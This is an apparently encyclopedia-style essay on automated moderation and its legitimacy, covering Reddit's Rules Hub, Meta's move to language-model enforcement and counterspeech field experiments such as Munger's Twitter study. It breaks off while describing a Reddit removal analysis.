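# Automated AI norm enforcement in online communities and its legitimacy

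## How automated systems correct and punish users online

Automated norm enforcement is the use of software to tell members of an online community that they have broken a rule or standard, or to penalize them for it. The software may be a simple filter that deletes any comment containing a listed word, or a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that assesses whether a comment breaks a rule written in ordinary English. Some of these systems are openly automated, while others use accounts that look like any other member's.

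Most large platforms use both software and people to enforce their rules. Reddit, a discussion site, has over 130 million daily visitors and more than 100,000 communities, according to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026). Volunteer moderators run each community, or "subreddit", and enforce its rules, while Reddit's staff enforce site-wide rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, does most of the enforcement there itself, using software, employees and contractors.

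The *enforcer* is the account, person or system that the user sees delivering the correction, which may not be the one that made the decision. For example, a moderator may write a rule and a language model may apply it, while the user sees only a message signed by "the moderators".

### One comment and what can happen to it

In an invented case, a newcomer to a cycling forum asks which electric bike to buy, and a member called Tomas types, "People like you should be run off the road." The forum has a rule against abuse.

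The earliest intervention comes before Tomas posts his comment. Software scans the draft and shows him a notice that it seems to break the rule. Reddit does this with Post Guidance for posts and a companion tool for comments. In March, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Post Guidance could now check the links in a draft against a community's rules and scan the titles of image posts. Only Tomas sees the notice, and he can rewrite the comment, drop it or, if the moderators allow it, post it anyway. He loses only a few seconds, so the notice enforces a norm without really being a *sanction*, meaning a penalty that an enforcer imposes for a breach.

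If Tomas posts the comment, another account can reply in the thread and ask him to reconsider. Researchers call this *counterspeech*, a direct reply to a hateful or abusive post that leaves the post in place. Software can find the comment, write the reply and publish it within seconds. Tomas sees a username, perhaps a picture, and a sentence or two. Unless the account is labeled as automated, he may be unable to tell whether a person wrote the reply. The newcomer and everyone else in the thread also see the exchange, which makes the reply a mild sanction because a public rebuke somewhat lowers his standing.

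A warning is usually sent privately by someone with the power to take further action. Software can send one as soon as a comment matches a rule, and can state both the rule and the penalty for the next breach. The warning might use the same words as counterspeech, but it carries a threat of punishment that an ordinary member cannot make.

An automated system can also remove Tomas's comment, either outright or through what Reddit calls filtering, which hides it until a moderator has looked at it. He may get a message that quotes the rule, a bare notice, or nothing at all, in which case he may go on assuming that people are reading him. The tools that Reddit announced in March include removal reasons that AI suggests to the moderator. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* describe a test of automatic notifications for users whose posts a moderator had removed without giving a reason. The notification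 links to the post but still gives no reason. In a statement quoted in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* (Hutchinson, 2026), Reddit listed "unclear removals" among the "invisible barriers" that new users meet. To address the same problem, Meta began to roll out a support chatbot worldwide in March. It is meant to make it easier for users to see why a post came down, what appeals are open to them and how an appeal is going, typically with a reply in under five seconds (Meta, 2026).

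Suspension locks a user out of their account, either for a few days or permanently. Software can detect the breach, count the user's earlier ones and close the account without a person taking part. The user sees a notice when they try to log in, usually with a way to appeal. Mistakes do the most harm at this step, because a user who loses an account also loses the contacts and years of posts attached to it. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to AI.

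### From keywords to intent

For years, the standard tool for Reddit's moderators was Automoderator, or Automod, which checks each new post or comment against conditions the moderators have written. A condition can concern a word, a phrase, a pattern of characters, the age of the account, or its "karma", a score based on other users' votes. When a condition is met, Automod takes the action the moderators chose for it. Writing good conditions takes some technical skill, and the person who had that skill may have left the community. Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, describes communities that still use Automod rules written by someone who disappeared years ago.

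A list of banned words misses comments like Tomas's, which contain no slurs or swear words, and it would flag a member who quotes a slur to complain about it. A moderator could add the phrase "run off the road" to the list, but on a cycling forum that would also catch people describing their accidents.

Rules Hub, which Reddit announced on August 5, 2026, uses a large language model to judge whether a post or comment violates a rule's "intent", rather than matching text. Moderators write the rules in plain language, choose which ones to automate, and decide whether the system sends a suspected violation to a queue for review, filters it, or removes it. They can test a rule on old posts before switching it on, and afterwards they can read logs that show why the system acted. "AI moderation" can therefore mean quite different things on two subreddits with the same software. On one, the system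 may only flag comments for moderators to review, while on the other it may remove them before any moderator sees them.

Reddit tested Rules Hub for some months with moderators from more than 700 communities. In August 2026 it opened the tool to newly created subreddits and planned a wider release for later that year. Horne reports that Reddit conceded the tool was not ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. Rules Hub and its companion tools will eventually take over Automod's enforcement work. According to The Next Web, Automod will keep its other functions, and Reddit promised to leave existing enforcement alone until it had worked with moderators to prove the replacements. There seems to have been no news of the wider release by early December 2026, so keyword rules probably still handle much of the enforcement in most established communities.

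Disagreement among moderators also limits how much a better reading of intent can help. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, examined 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 subreddits over five years and found that moderators disagreed in one case out of seven. Almost half of the disputed cases involved an automated decision. Language models struggled to settle the disputed cases, and the researchers found, using information-theoretic measures, that these cases are inherently harder to decide than undisputed ones. Newer models may well do better than the ones they tested. But where a community's moderators disagree about whether a remark is banter or abuse, there may be no single intent for any model to find. Automatic removal then settles the dispute for one side without anyone having decided that it should.

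### Meta's announcement and what followed

According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta had used AI for years to find spam and abuse, and had paid firms such as Accenture to review posts by hand. In March 2026 the company announced that it would introduce more advanced AI systems, built on large language models, "over the next few years" and rely less on outside firms. It said the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages, and can interpret slang, regional code words and emoji. In early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details. These results concern solicitation and fraud, and are little evidence of how well the systems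 would judge a remark like Tomas's, which is difficult because of its tone and who is talking to whom.

According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), human experts still write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision when a user appeals a disabled account. Meta compares each model with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it has consistently outperformed the current methods.

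The change has happened faster than "the next few years" suggested. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe the company as beginning to deploy the new systems. Citing the Financial Times, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reports that the shift already covers half of all human review requests, with a goal of 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. It adds that some insiders think this pace is too fast. The models were trained partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, so they have presumably learned some of the reviewers' mistakes as well.

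Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reported that the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida all faced restrictions on Meta's platforms in the autumn of 2026, and that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time. Meta says people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but Constantin describes appeals that lead to more AI. Both could be true if most users never get as far as a final decision.

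In October, the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, opened a study of language models in content moderation that draws on confidential early access to Meta's system. The Board had earlier welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, and had warned about bias, invented outputs and language models' trouble with sarcasm and humour. In its announcement, *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks the public for views on issues including how cases should reach a human reviewer and what companies should tell users about appeals.

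### Whether it works, whether users accept it, whether it is right

People who say automated enforcement "works" may mean that it changes behaviour, that users accept it, or that it is justified. Each claim requires different evidence.

Behaviour is the easiest effect to observe, but it is still easy to misread. *Compliance* means that a user stays in the community and no longer breaks the rule. *Withdrawal* means that the user posts much less after a sanction, or leaves; some researchers call this self-censorship. Suppose Tomas used to write ten comments a week, two of them abusive. If he now writes ten and none is abusive, he has complied. If he writes none, he has withdrawn, but the count of abusive comments falls from two to zero in both cases. If he writes five, one of them abusive, the count has halved but the abusive share is still 20%. A reported drop in abuse is therefore hard to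 interpret without knowing what the researchers counted and whether they tracked users who left.

A sanction can also backfire by provoking *reactance*, psychologists' term for the resistance people put up when they feel someone is threatening their freedom. Tomas might post more abuse, send the moderators a furious message, or quit in anger. Reactance is a motive, so it can't be observed directly in the data, where a user who leaves in anger looks the same as one who leaves in embarrassment.

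Whether users accept an enforcer depends on its *perceived legitimacy*, their belief that it has the right to decide and that they ought to obey it. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the enforcer in fact has that right, whatever users believe. Surveys can measure perceived legitimacy, but establishing normative legitimacy requires an argument, for example about consent, fairness or who answers for mistakes. Platforms do make such arguments. In its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), filed with the state of California, Reddit calls its layered system "akin to a democracy" because everyone can vote on posts, organise and follow common rules. This claim to normative legitimacy is contestable, since members do not normally elect their moderators.

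The three answers can differ in Tomas's case. Imagine that software removes his comment and sends him a polite warning that cites the rule. He stops writing such comments but posts as often as before. When asked, he says the system was fair because software treats everyone alike. He does not know that the moderators, who dislike his faction in the forum's long quarrel over electric bikes, switched the rule on only for his side. The sanction changed his behaviour and he accepts it, but it was not justified, at least if justified enforcement must be even-handed. If he found out, he would probably soon stop accepting the sanction, even though its justification would not have changed.

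Enforcement also affects people other than Tomas. Researchers call members' beliefs about what people in a community actually do *descriptive norms*, and their beliefs about what people there think one ought to do *prescriptive norms*. Reddit's content policy similarly attributes a community's culture both to explicit rules and, implicitly, to votes and discussion. The form of enforcement should affect both kinds of belief. Silent removal may improve the descriptive norm because nobody in the thread appears to be abusive, but onlookers never learn that anyone objected. A public reply shows them the objection but leaves the abuse visible.

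### Identity, status and artificiality

People who ask whether users listen to machines tend to conflate three properties of an enforcer. *Social identity* is the group the enforcer appears to belong to, such as a race, party, religion or the community itself. A user's *in-group* is the people that user counts as their own kind. *Status* is the enforcer's standing, which may come from a large following or an office such as moderator. *Artificiality* is being a machine, or seeming to be one.

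Real enforcers combine three properties: whether they are human or software, whether they belong to the user's in-group, and whether they have official authority. Automod is plainly software and has no race or party, but it acts with the moderators' authority. A fellow cyclist who tells Tomas to calm down is human and belongs to his in-group, but has no official role. If Tomas heeds Automod and ignores the cyclist, the reason might be that Automod is a machine, or merely that it can delete his comments. To tell which, a researcher has to vary one property and hold the other two constant, for instance by sending the same message from two moderator accounts, only one of which is labelled "bot".

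Users can also mistake a machine for a person, or a person for a machine. A program with a human name and photograph does not look artificial and presents a social identity it does not have, while a person who pastes in stock replies may strike users as a bot. *Disclosure*, telling users that the enforcer is a machine, changes only what they believe about it. *Covert machine moral influence* is a machine's attempt, without this disclosure, to change what people think is right or how they behave. Whether such influence is justified remains a question even when it makes a forum kinder.

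Four views of enforcement put the weight in different places:

- Compliance depends on who delivers the sanction, so that words which move a user when they come from the in-group, or from someone of high status, may fail when a stranger uses them.
- An impersonal machine gets more compliance than a person, because users find it harder to take its corrections as a personal attack or a partisan one.
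- Fair procedure matters more than the enforcer, so that people will accept a decision from a human or a machine if it comes with *procedural justice*: a hearing, neutrality, respect and reasons.
- People must answer for enforcement, and a system whose decisions no identifiable person has to explain or put right has no rightful claim to obedience, however well its users behave.

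## The view that compliance depends on who delivers the sanction

Suppose two accounts send Tomas the same message, asking him to leave the newcomer alone. One belongs to a well-known member who has ridden with many of the forum's members. The other belongs to a stranger who has never posted there and has a car as a profile picture. People who think compliance depends on the enforcer expect Tomas to listen to the cyclist and to ignore or insult the stranger.

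On this view, a rebuke works by informing someone about a group's norms. Tomas already knows that some people dislike abuse, but he may not know that cyclists like him dislike it. Another cyclist is the best person to tell him, especially a respected one. Other members copy respected cyclists, so their disapproval is a good guide to what the group will tolerate. Tomas learns nothing about the group's norms from a stranger's disapproval. He may even take it as a reason to carry on, since annoying outsiders is one way to show loyalty.

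### Norms, groups and status

The argument draws on social identity theory, which the psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979. They held that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to, and want those groups to compare well with others. According to one part of the theory, a positive and distinctive in-group raises its members' self-esteem, which leads them to favour it. Rivera, Vu and Backstrom (2024) pooled 103 effect sizes to test that part in *Self-esteem, ingroup favoritism, and outgroup evaluations*. The claim about enforcement requires only that people take their group's standards as their own and learn them from other members.

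The social identity model of deindividuation effects, or SIDE, extends the theory to anonymity. According to SIDE, people who cannot be identified lose their sense of being a particular individual but become more aware of being a group member. On an anonymous cycling forum, for example, members may know little about one another except that they are cyclists. An anonymous user should therefore respond more to the group's norms, whereas psychologists used to think that anonymity made people lose their self-awareness and stop responding to social pressure.

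The status of the person who delivers a sanction is a separate reason to heed it. *Social referents* are people whom others watch to learn what is normal, such as popular pupils in a school. A referent's behaviour should shift beliefs about the norm more than an ordinary member's does, because everyone knows that others are watching the referent too.

Studies of criticism also support the view, though less directly. People tend to take criticism of their group worse from an outsider than from a member, which is known as the *intergroup sensitivity effect*. Thürmer and McCrea (2018), in *Beyond motivated reasoning*, studied hostile reactions to outsiders' critical comments. In a 2021 follow-up, they wrote that most of the classic studies were too small and relied on self-reports that had no consequences. Their larger, pre-registered experiment found the effect in behaviour as well. The gap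 between reactions to insider and outsider critics was even wider among people who did not belong to the criticised group. Thürmer and McCrea concluded that people are enforcing a general rule about who may criticise whom, rather than just defending their own side. If so, an outsider who rebukes Tomas may annoy onlookers in the thread as well as Tomas himself.

The effect also appeared among African American, European American and Latino students in *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023). But in three experiments reported in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, the insider's advantage disappeared when people felt their group was under threat, apparently because they began to suspect the critic's motives. A cyclist who defends the newcomer during the forum's quarrel over electric bikes might therefore look like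 a traitor. These studies also differ from online enforcement because they concern criticism of a whole group, whereas an enforcer usually criticises what one user has done.

### Munger's experiment on racist slurs

The political scientist Kevin Munger (2016), in *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*, tested this view on Twitter in August and September 2015. He searched for tweets in which one user had directed the n-word at another. He then downloaded up to 1,000 of each sender's recent tweets and kept only senders who used offensive words in at least 3% of them, the cutoff for the top quarter of 450 randomly chosen accounts. He read the profiles and conversations himself and excluded anyone who was not a white man, anyone who seemed to be a minor, and pairs of users who appeared to be friends joking with each other. This left 242 users.

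Munger chose this slur partly because it made the test hard. Everyone who aims it at a stranger knows that it is offensive, so a rebuke could hardly work by teaching them that, but it could still change their idea of what people like them would tolerate.

He assigned 51 of the users to a control group that received no message. Each of the others got a reply from one of four kinds of account:

- a white man with many followers (50 users)
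- a white man with few followers (49 users)
- a black man with many followers (48 users)
- a black man with few followers (44 users)

The accounts had cartoon portraits that were identical except for skin colour, and names that Americans tend to associate with one race, such as Greg or Rasheed. Munger bought followers for some of the accounts, giving them between 500 and 550, while the others had ten at most. Every account sent the same message within 24 hours of the slur. It opened with "Hey man" and reminded the user that real people are hurt when he harasses them with that kind of language. Only the user and people who clicked on his original tweet could see it.

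Munger calls these accounts "bots", but he ran them himself and presented them as people. They posted small talk about strawberry season and shared news articles, and only three of the 242 users accused them of being bots. The experiment varied the accounts' apparent social identity and status but not whether they seemed human, so its results can't show how people respond to an enforcer they know is a machine. The users had not agreed to take part and never learned that they had, which raises ethical questions.

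The main outcome was how many times a day each user tweeted the slur. Munger compared each of the four groups with the control group, adjusting for each user's follower count and how often the user had tweeted the slur in the previous two months. He had predicted that the white man with many followers would have the largest effect and the black man with few followers the smallest.

Only the white man with many followers produced a statistically significant reduction in use of the slur. Users who heard from him cut their daily use by 0.26 more than the control group did over the first week, 0.16 more over two weeks and 0.11 more over a month. After two months, Munger could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. He estimates that the 50 men in this group used the slur 186 fewer times in the month after the message, or between three and four fewer times each, with nearly two of those in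 the first week. The estimated reductions for the other three accounts were smaller and not significant. The two accounts that Munger had expected to do moderately well did no better than the one he had expected to do worst.

Munger counted slurs, not the share of tweets that contained one, so his measure cannot fully separate users who complied from users who tweeted less. He also recorded zero slurs for users whose later tweets he could not collect because they had made their accounts private, deleted them or been banned. In the group that heard from the high-follower white man, 18% of users tweeted fewer than 25 times after the message, compared with 16% of the control group and 4% of those who heard from the high-follower black man. But when Munger assumed that the missing users had kept using slurs at the same rate as before, the first-week reduction was still 0.25 slurs a day. Missing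 accounts therefore did not produce the result, though a general fall in tweeting might have contributed.

About 30% of the users who got a message replied, some abusively. Munger suspects that this reactance reduced the measured effect in the first week. The rate and tone of the replies were similar for all four accounts, and users directed the slur at the white accounts about as often as at the black ones. If outsiders provoked resistance, the black accounts should have received more of these replies, or nastier ones.

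### Anonymous and identifiable users

Anonymous users responded more than identifiable ones, although Munger had expected them to respond less because they would care less about their standing. Of the 242 users, 158 showed neither a real name nor a photograph of themselves. Among these, messages from the white man with many followers reduced use of the slur by 0.34 a day in the first week, but the effect was no longer significant over a month. Among the 84 who showed a name, a face or both, no account's messages reduced use of the slur, and those who heard from the black man with few followers increased their use by 0.28 a day in the first week.

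This is the only evidence in the experiment that a rebuke from an outsider backfires. The pattern fits SIDE, since anonymous users responded to a member of their group. But users choose whether to be anonymous, and Munger warns that the anonymous and non-anonymous men may differ in other ways that explain the result.

Another difficulty is that the anonymous users, who account for the effect, had no names or photographs from which to judge their race. It is therefore less certain that a white man was "in-group" for all of them.

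### Partisan and sectarian abuse

In a related experiment in October 2016, during the American presidential campaign, Munger (2020, *Don’t @ Me*) used accounts he controlled to rebuke people who were being uncivil to political opponents. Messages with a moral appeal reduced incivility more in the first week than messages without one, but neither kind had a significant effect on the first day. He also varied the type of moral appeal, expecting Republicans and Democrats to respond to different ones, but found no such difference. Anonymity again affected how users responded.

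The partisan experiment mainly compares messages, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier finding about senders. But if a moral appeal changes the result, the sender can't be the only thing that matters. The delay of more than a day also fits Munger's earlier suspicion that immediate reactions to a rebuke poorly predict later behavior.

In *#No2Sectarianism*, Siegel and Badaan (2020) identified 957 Arabic-language Twitter users in early 2018 who had posted at least one of six slurs against Shia Muslims, such as a word for "rejectionist" that implies that Shia have abandoned true Islam. A control group received no message, and the other users received one of five messages. One message appealed to a shared Arab identity and another to a shared religious identity. Two more made the same appeals with an endorsement from elite figures, and the fifth made no appeal to identity.

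The table gives the change in the number of anti-Shia tweets per user, compared with the control group.

| Message | Day 1 | Days 2–7 | Days 8–14 | Days 15–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared religion, endorsed by elites | −0.9 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −6.4 |
| Shared religion | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| Shared Arab identity, endorsed by elites | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Shared Arab identity | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
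| No appeal to identity | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.7 |

Only the endorsed religious message had significant effects, which appeared in all four periods. The share of users' tweets that were anti-Shia was also 8 to 14 percentage points lower after this message, depending on the period. Users who kept tweeting had therefore changed what they tweeted, which is better evidence of compliance than Munger's count of slurs.

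Users who got this message cut their anti-Shia tweets by about 0.9 on the first day, but the average for the whole sample the day before was only 0.8. These users must have started somewhat above average, so part of the fall could be a return to normal. The result still holds in models that control for each user's earlier count. It also holds when Siegel and Badaan leave out the users they contacted on any one date, with the reduction in the last period staying between 5.7 and 7.1 tweets.

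A survey experiment in Lebanon had similar results. Compared with a control group, people who had read the endorsed religious appeal rated sectarian tweets lower, while those who had read an unendorsed appeal to national identity rated them slightly higher.

In both field experiments, identity and status worked only in combination. In Munger's experiment, white men with few followers had little effect, and in Siegel and Badaan's, religious appeals had little effect without an endorsement. Supporters of this view can fairly say that a social referent has to be someone the user both identifies with and looks up to.

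Siegel and Badaan's experiment is less like Munger's than it first appears. They seem to have sent every message from one persona, Mohammed Ahmed, and varied only the text. Users read that elites agreed with the message, but never heard from the elites themselves. The shared identity was also different. Munger's white accounts shared an identity with the man they were rebuking, while the religious message reminded users that the people they were insulting were fellow Muslims. That reminder might reduce hostility by making the target seem less foreign, whoever delivers it. And if an elite-endorsed appeal to shared identity were enough, the Arab message should have worked too.

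One of Siegel and Badaan's subsidiary results may better support the underlying theory. They divided users by how many of their Twitter friends posted anti-Shia content. The message with no appeal to identity reduced anti-Shia tweets on the first day by about 0.9 among users with few such friends, but increased them by about 0.6 among users with many. This is what one would expect if people take their norms from those they follow, and it suggests that a rebuke from a stranger is weakest in the circles where abuse is most common.

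### What the experiments were large enough to detect

A result that is "not significant" may mean that an enforcer had no effect, or that the experiment had too few users to find it. Suppose an outcome has standard deviation σ, a measure of how much it varies from user to user, and each group has *n* users. The difference between two group averages then has a standard error of σ × √(2/*n*), which is roughly how far it tends to stray by chance. A researcher who uses the usual 5% threshold counts a difference as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that bar in 80% of repeated experiments, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in all. The smallest effect that such an experiment can reliably detect is therefore

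2.8 × √(2/*n*) standard deviations.

With 50 users in each group, this comes to 2.8 × √(2/50) = 0.56. In a bell-shaped distribution, an effect of that size would put the average rebuked user below about 71% of the control group. Many useful interventions have smaller effects. The table applies the formula to both experiments, assuming equal group sizes.

| Comparison | Users per group | Smallest detectable effect (standard deviations) |
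|---|---|---|
| Munger, all users | about 50 | 0.56 |
| Munger, anonymous users | about 32 | 0.70 |
| Munger, identifiable users | about 17 | 0.96 |
| Siegel and Badaan, all users | about 160 | 0.31 |
| Siegel and Badaan, users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq | about 30 | 0.72 |

These figures are somewhat pessimistic for Munger because he adjusted for each user's earlier behaviour. If past use of the slur explained half of the variation in later use, the 0.56 would fall to about 0.40. But counts of abuse are highly skewed, so a few prolific users can shift the average of a small group. The typical user in Siegel and Badaan's sample had posted three anti-Shia tweets in the month before the experiment, while one had posted 350.

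Munger's three null results are therefore weak evidence that those accounts had no effect. An account presented as a black man with many followers might reduce use of the slur by 0.3 standard deviations, a worthwhile reduction that an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect.

The view is about differences between accounts, where the formula matters even more. Munger compared each account with the control group and found a significant effect for only one of the four. This does not show that the successful account did better than the others. If the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations for the high-follower white man's account and 0.3 for the low-follower white man's, an experiment with 50 users per group would detect the difference only about one time in six. To detect it 80% of the time, Munger would have needed about 390 users per group, or nearly 2,000 in all.

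Munger goes further and describes the two factors as "multiplicative", meaning that followers help only if the sender is white. Testing that requires comparing how much followers add for white accounts with how much they add for black accounts. This comparison uses all four groups and is noisier, with a smallest detectable effect of 2.8 × √(4/50), or about 0.79. The sample was therefore too small to establish an interaction of ordinary size.

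Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. With 50 users per group and no adjustment, an estimate has to reach about 0.39 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.3, every significant estimate in the expected direction would overstate it by at least 30%. The high-follower white male account probably did reduce use of the slur, since Munger had predicted that it would do best, but the reduction may well be smaller than 0.26 uses a day.

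The effect of follower count is also puzzling because users had to open the account's profile to see it, whereas the portrait and name appeared in the reply itself. Munger could not tell who opened the profile. To anyone who did not, the two kinds of white account looked practically the same. If only half of users looked, follower count must have influenced them twice as much as the averages suggest.

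The evidence for the apparent backlash among identifiable users is even weaker. With about 17 men per group, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of nearly one standard deviation. Munger also compared two subgroups across four accounts and three periods, and about one of those 24 comparisons would be significant by chance even if no account had any effect. The increase of 0.28 a day justifies another experiment, but it is a poor basis for advising black users not to object to racism.

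Siegel and Badaan provide stronger evidence, and it is good evidence of a difference between two messages, not just between one message and silence. In the last period, the endorsed religious message did better than the same appeal without an endorsement by 7.8 tweets per user. Judging by how much users varied, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 tweets, so the gap is more than four times what chance would typically produce.

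They found no significant effect, though, in the first two weeks among users in Yemen, Syria and Iraq. They suggest that criticism on Twitter may mean little to people living amid sectarian violence, but add that the sample may be too small. The small sample seems the more likely explanation, because in the last period the endorsed religious message had nearly the same estimated effect in those countries (−6.2 tweets) as in the Gulf (−6.7).

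### Later work and a changed platform

The study closest to a replication of Munger's experiment is Cypris's (2024) dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*. Cypris replied to Twitter users who had posted a racial slur, pointing out the harm it does. As in Munger's design, the replying account had the ethnicity of either the offender or the insulted group, and either many followers or few. Cypris also distinguished average offenders from radical ones and tracked bystanders.

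Munger's four accounts differed in how well they worked. Cypris considers two explanations for why counterspeech works, that users learn what their in-group approves of or that they come to see hate speech as more serious. Only the first requires the enforcer to belong to the user's in-group. An outsider, especially a member of the insulted group, might be just as good at showing that hate speech does harm. Across the experiments in Cypris's dissertation, counterspeech affected both beliefs and could reduce later hate speech by both offenders and bystanders. Those findings support counterspeech in general more than Munger's ranking of the four accounts.

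Research on warnings suggests that authority can also help. *Short of Suspension* reports a pre-registered experiment in which researchers warned Twitter users that hateful language could lead to suspension. The warnings reduced such language for a week, and the versions designed to seem legitimate to the user appeared to work best. As in the Arabic study, however, the researchers conveyed legitimacy through the content of the message.

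Few others have studied this question. *Behind the Counter* (2024), a study of why people write counterspeech, notes that there was still little research on how a counterspeaker's race and online presence affect the result, and that researchers disagree about whether counterspeech works at all.

Twitter has changed since 2015. It got a new owner in 2022 and a new name, X, in 2023. It now sells the check mark that it once gave to well-known people after verifying who they were, so the mark is no longer a reliable sign of status. Its users and its rules on abuse are also different. Munger doubts that findings like his last. In *Knowledge Decays* he argues that online behaviour changes so fast that a study's age is a major source of error, whereas most of social science has more pressing ones. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* replies that this may be too pessimistic, because researchers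 who understand why something happened can use that knowledge to judge where it will happen again.

If that reply is right, the general mechanism should still hold even if the particular numbers no longer do. People probably still learn norms from those they identify with and look up to, since the evidence for this comes from schools and laboratories as well as Twitter. There is much less reason to think that 500 followers still signal high status, or that an account with a cartoon portrait still passes for a real, concerned person. Munger expected users to respond less to an account they suspected was fake. Software can now write a convincing profile and months of small talk in seconds, so a stranger who offers a friendly rebuke may find it harder to pass as one of the group.

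## The view that an impersonal machine gets more compliance

People who think impersonal enforcement works better expect users to accept a decision more readily from an openly automated moderator than from a person, and to go on posting within the rules. Suppose a moderator called Petra removes Tomas's comment and quotes a rule. They argued last month, so he can tell himself that she removed it because she dislikes him. That excuse is harder to believe if Automod removes the comment and quotes the same rule.

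Their argument is partly about reactance. A rebuke from Petra can feel like one person trying to control another, whereas a rule that software applies to everyone may feel more like a speed bump. The argument is also about shame. Petra has read Tomas's comment and probably thinks less of him for it. If only software had handled the comment, he could come back the next day without facing someone who remembers it. They therefore expect less withdrawal as well as less resistance.

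On this view, Tomas already knows the rule well enough, and his pride keeps him from following it. Munger's experiment was based on a different explanation, that compliance depends on the speaker's identity. Tomas would then be misbehaving because he hasn't learned what people like him disapprove of, which a machine is poorly suited to teach him.

### What people assume about machines

The *machine heuristic* is a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine will do a job better than a person. In an experiment reported in *Machine Heuristic* (2019), 160 people making airline reservations were more willing to give their credit card details to a machine agent than to a human one. A later paper with the same title, *Machine heuristic* (2024), used three surveys with 1,129 respondents to build a scale for measuring this assumption. The surveys produced six groups of words that people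 associate with machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex.

An automated moderator needs users to see it as fair. If they also see it as rigid, that could help because a rigid enforcer has no favourites, or hurt because it makes no exceptions.

In *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, Molina and Sundar (2022) distinguish a positive machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more accurate and precise than people, from a negative one, the assumption that machines cannot make nuanced, subjective judgements. They found that trust in other people, fear of AI, political ideology and "power usage" (roughly, how much someone uses technology) all help predict which heuristic a user applies to content moderation. People who distrust other humans tend to think better of machines, and according to Penn State's account of the research, conservatives were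 more likely to trust AI moderation. A bot might therefore have its largest advantage on a forum whose members already think the moderators are biased.

On average, people may not trust an AI moderator more than a human one. In *When AI moderates online content* (2022), 676 people saw decisions about hate speech and suicidal ideation that came from an AI system, a human or both together. They trusted the AI as much as the human, but their trust depended on which heuristic the mention of AI brought to mind. Content also mattered in an experiment described in Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment*, where participants saw one user harass another and then saw a human, an AI or an unnamed source moderate the comment. They doubted the AI more than the others only when it was unclear whether the comment was harassment. Participants in both studies were judging as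 outsiders, which is easier to do calmly than judging a moderator that has just deleted one's own comment.

Machines can also provoke reactance, evidently even in people who know that a machine's orders aren't personal. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compared three styles of chatbot feedback and found that the polite style aroused the least anger and seemed least threatening to people's freedom. Participants who got the direct style remarked on its "blunt" tone, and some found it annoying.

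*The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), which covers Britain and the United States, describes an "AI penalty": people perceived a greater threat to their freedom when AI rather than a person approached them. In Britain, but not in the United States, the penalty was smaller among people who tend to avoid political conversations. That exception fits the impersonality view, since people who find such conversations uncomfortable have the most to gain from not having them with a person. But people may well react differently when a moderator takes something away from them than when a campaign asks them for something.

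### What followed 11.8 million removals on Reddit

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied behaviour rather than opinions. They collected 11,795,036 removal events on Reddit from January 2021 to December 2025, each with a public comment in which a moderator's account explained the removal and named the user. The data therefore exclude removals that were silent or explained only in a private message. They then compared each user's posting before and after the removal.

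They sorted the enforcers by username:

- An account with "bot" or "auto" in its name counted as a bot. There were 967 of these, and they posted 86% of the explanations.
- An account with "modteam" in its name counted as a shared team account, which lets moderators act without showing which of them did so. These posted 557,065 explanations.
- Any other account counted as a personal one, presumably run by a human. These posted 1,074,185 explanations.

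All three kinds of account act with the moderators' authority, so a difference in official power should not explain the results.

Zhou and colleagues gave each user a score between 0 and 1 for withdrawal and another for resistance. The withdrawal score depends on *x*, the logarithm of the number of posts in a fixed period after the removal divided by the number in an equal period before it, counting the removed post:

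P(withdrawal) = 1 / (1 + e^(1.443(*x* + 1.846)))

The score passes 0.5 when a user's posting falls to about 16% of its earlier level. Only one in twenty Reddit users has a drop that steep in an ordinary month.

The resistance score depends on *r*, the number of further removals divided by the sum of later posts and further removals:

P(resistance) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(*r* − 0.5)))

The paper's printed formula has 0.2 instead of 20, but its text gives 20, and only 20 fits the reported median score. The score stays close to zero until *r* approaches one half, then rises steeply.

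Compliance has no measure of its own. Zhou and colleagues define it as the absence of both other responses:

P(compliance) = (1 − P(withdrawal)) × (1 − P(resistance))

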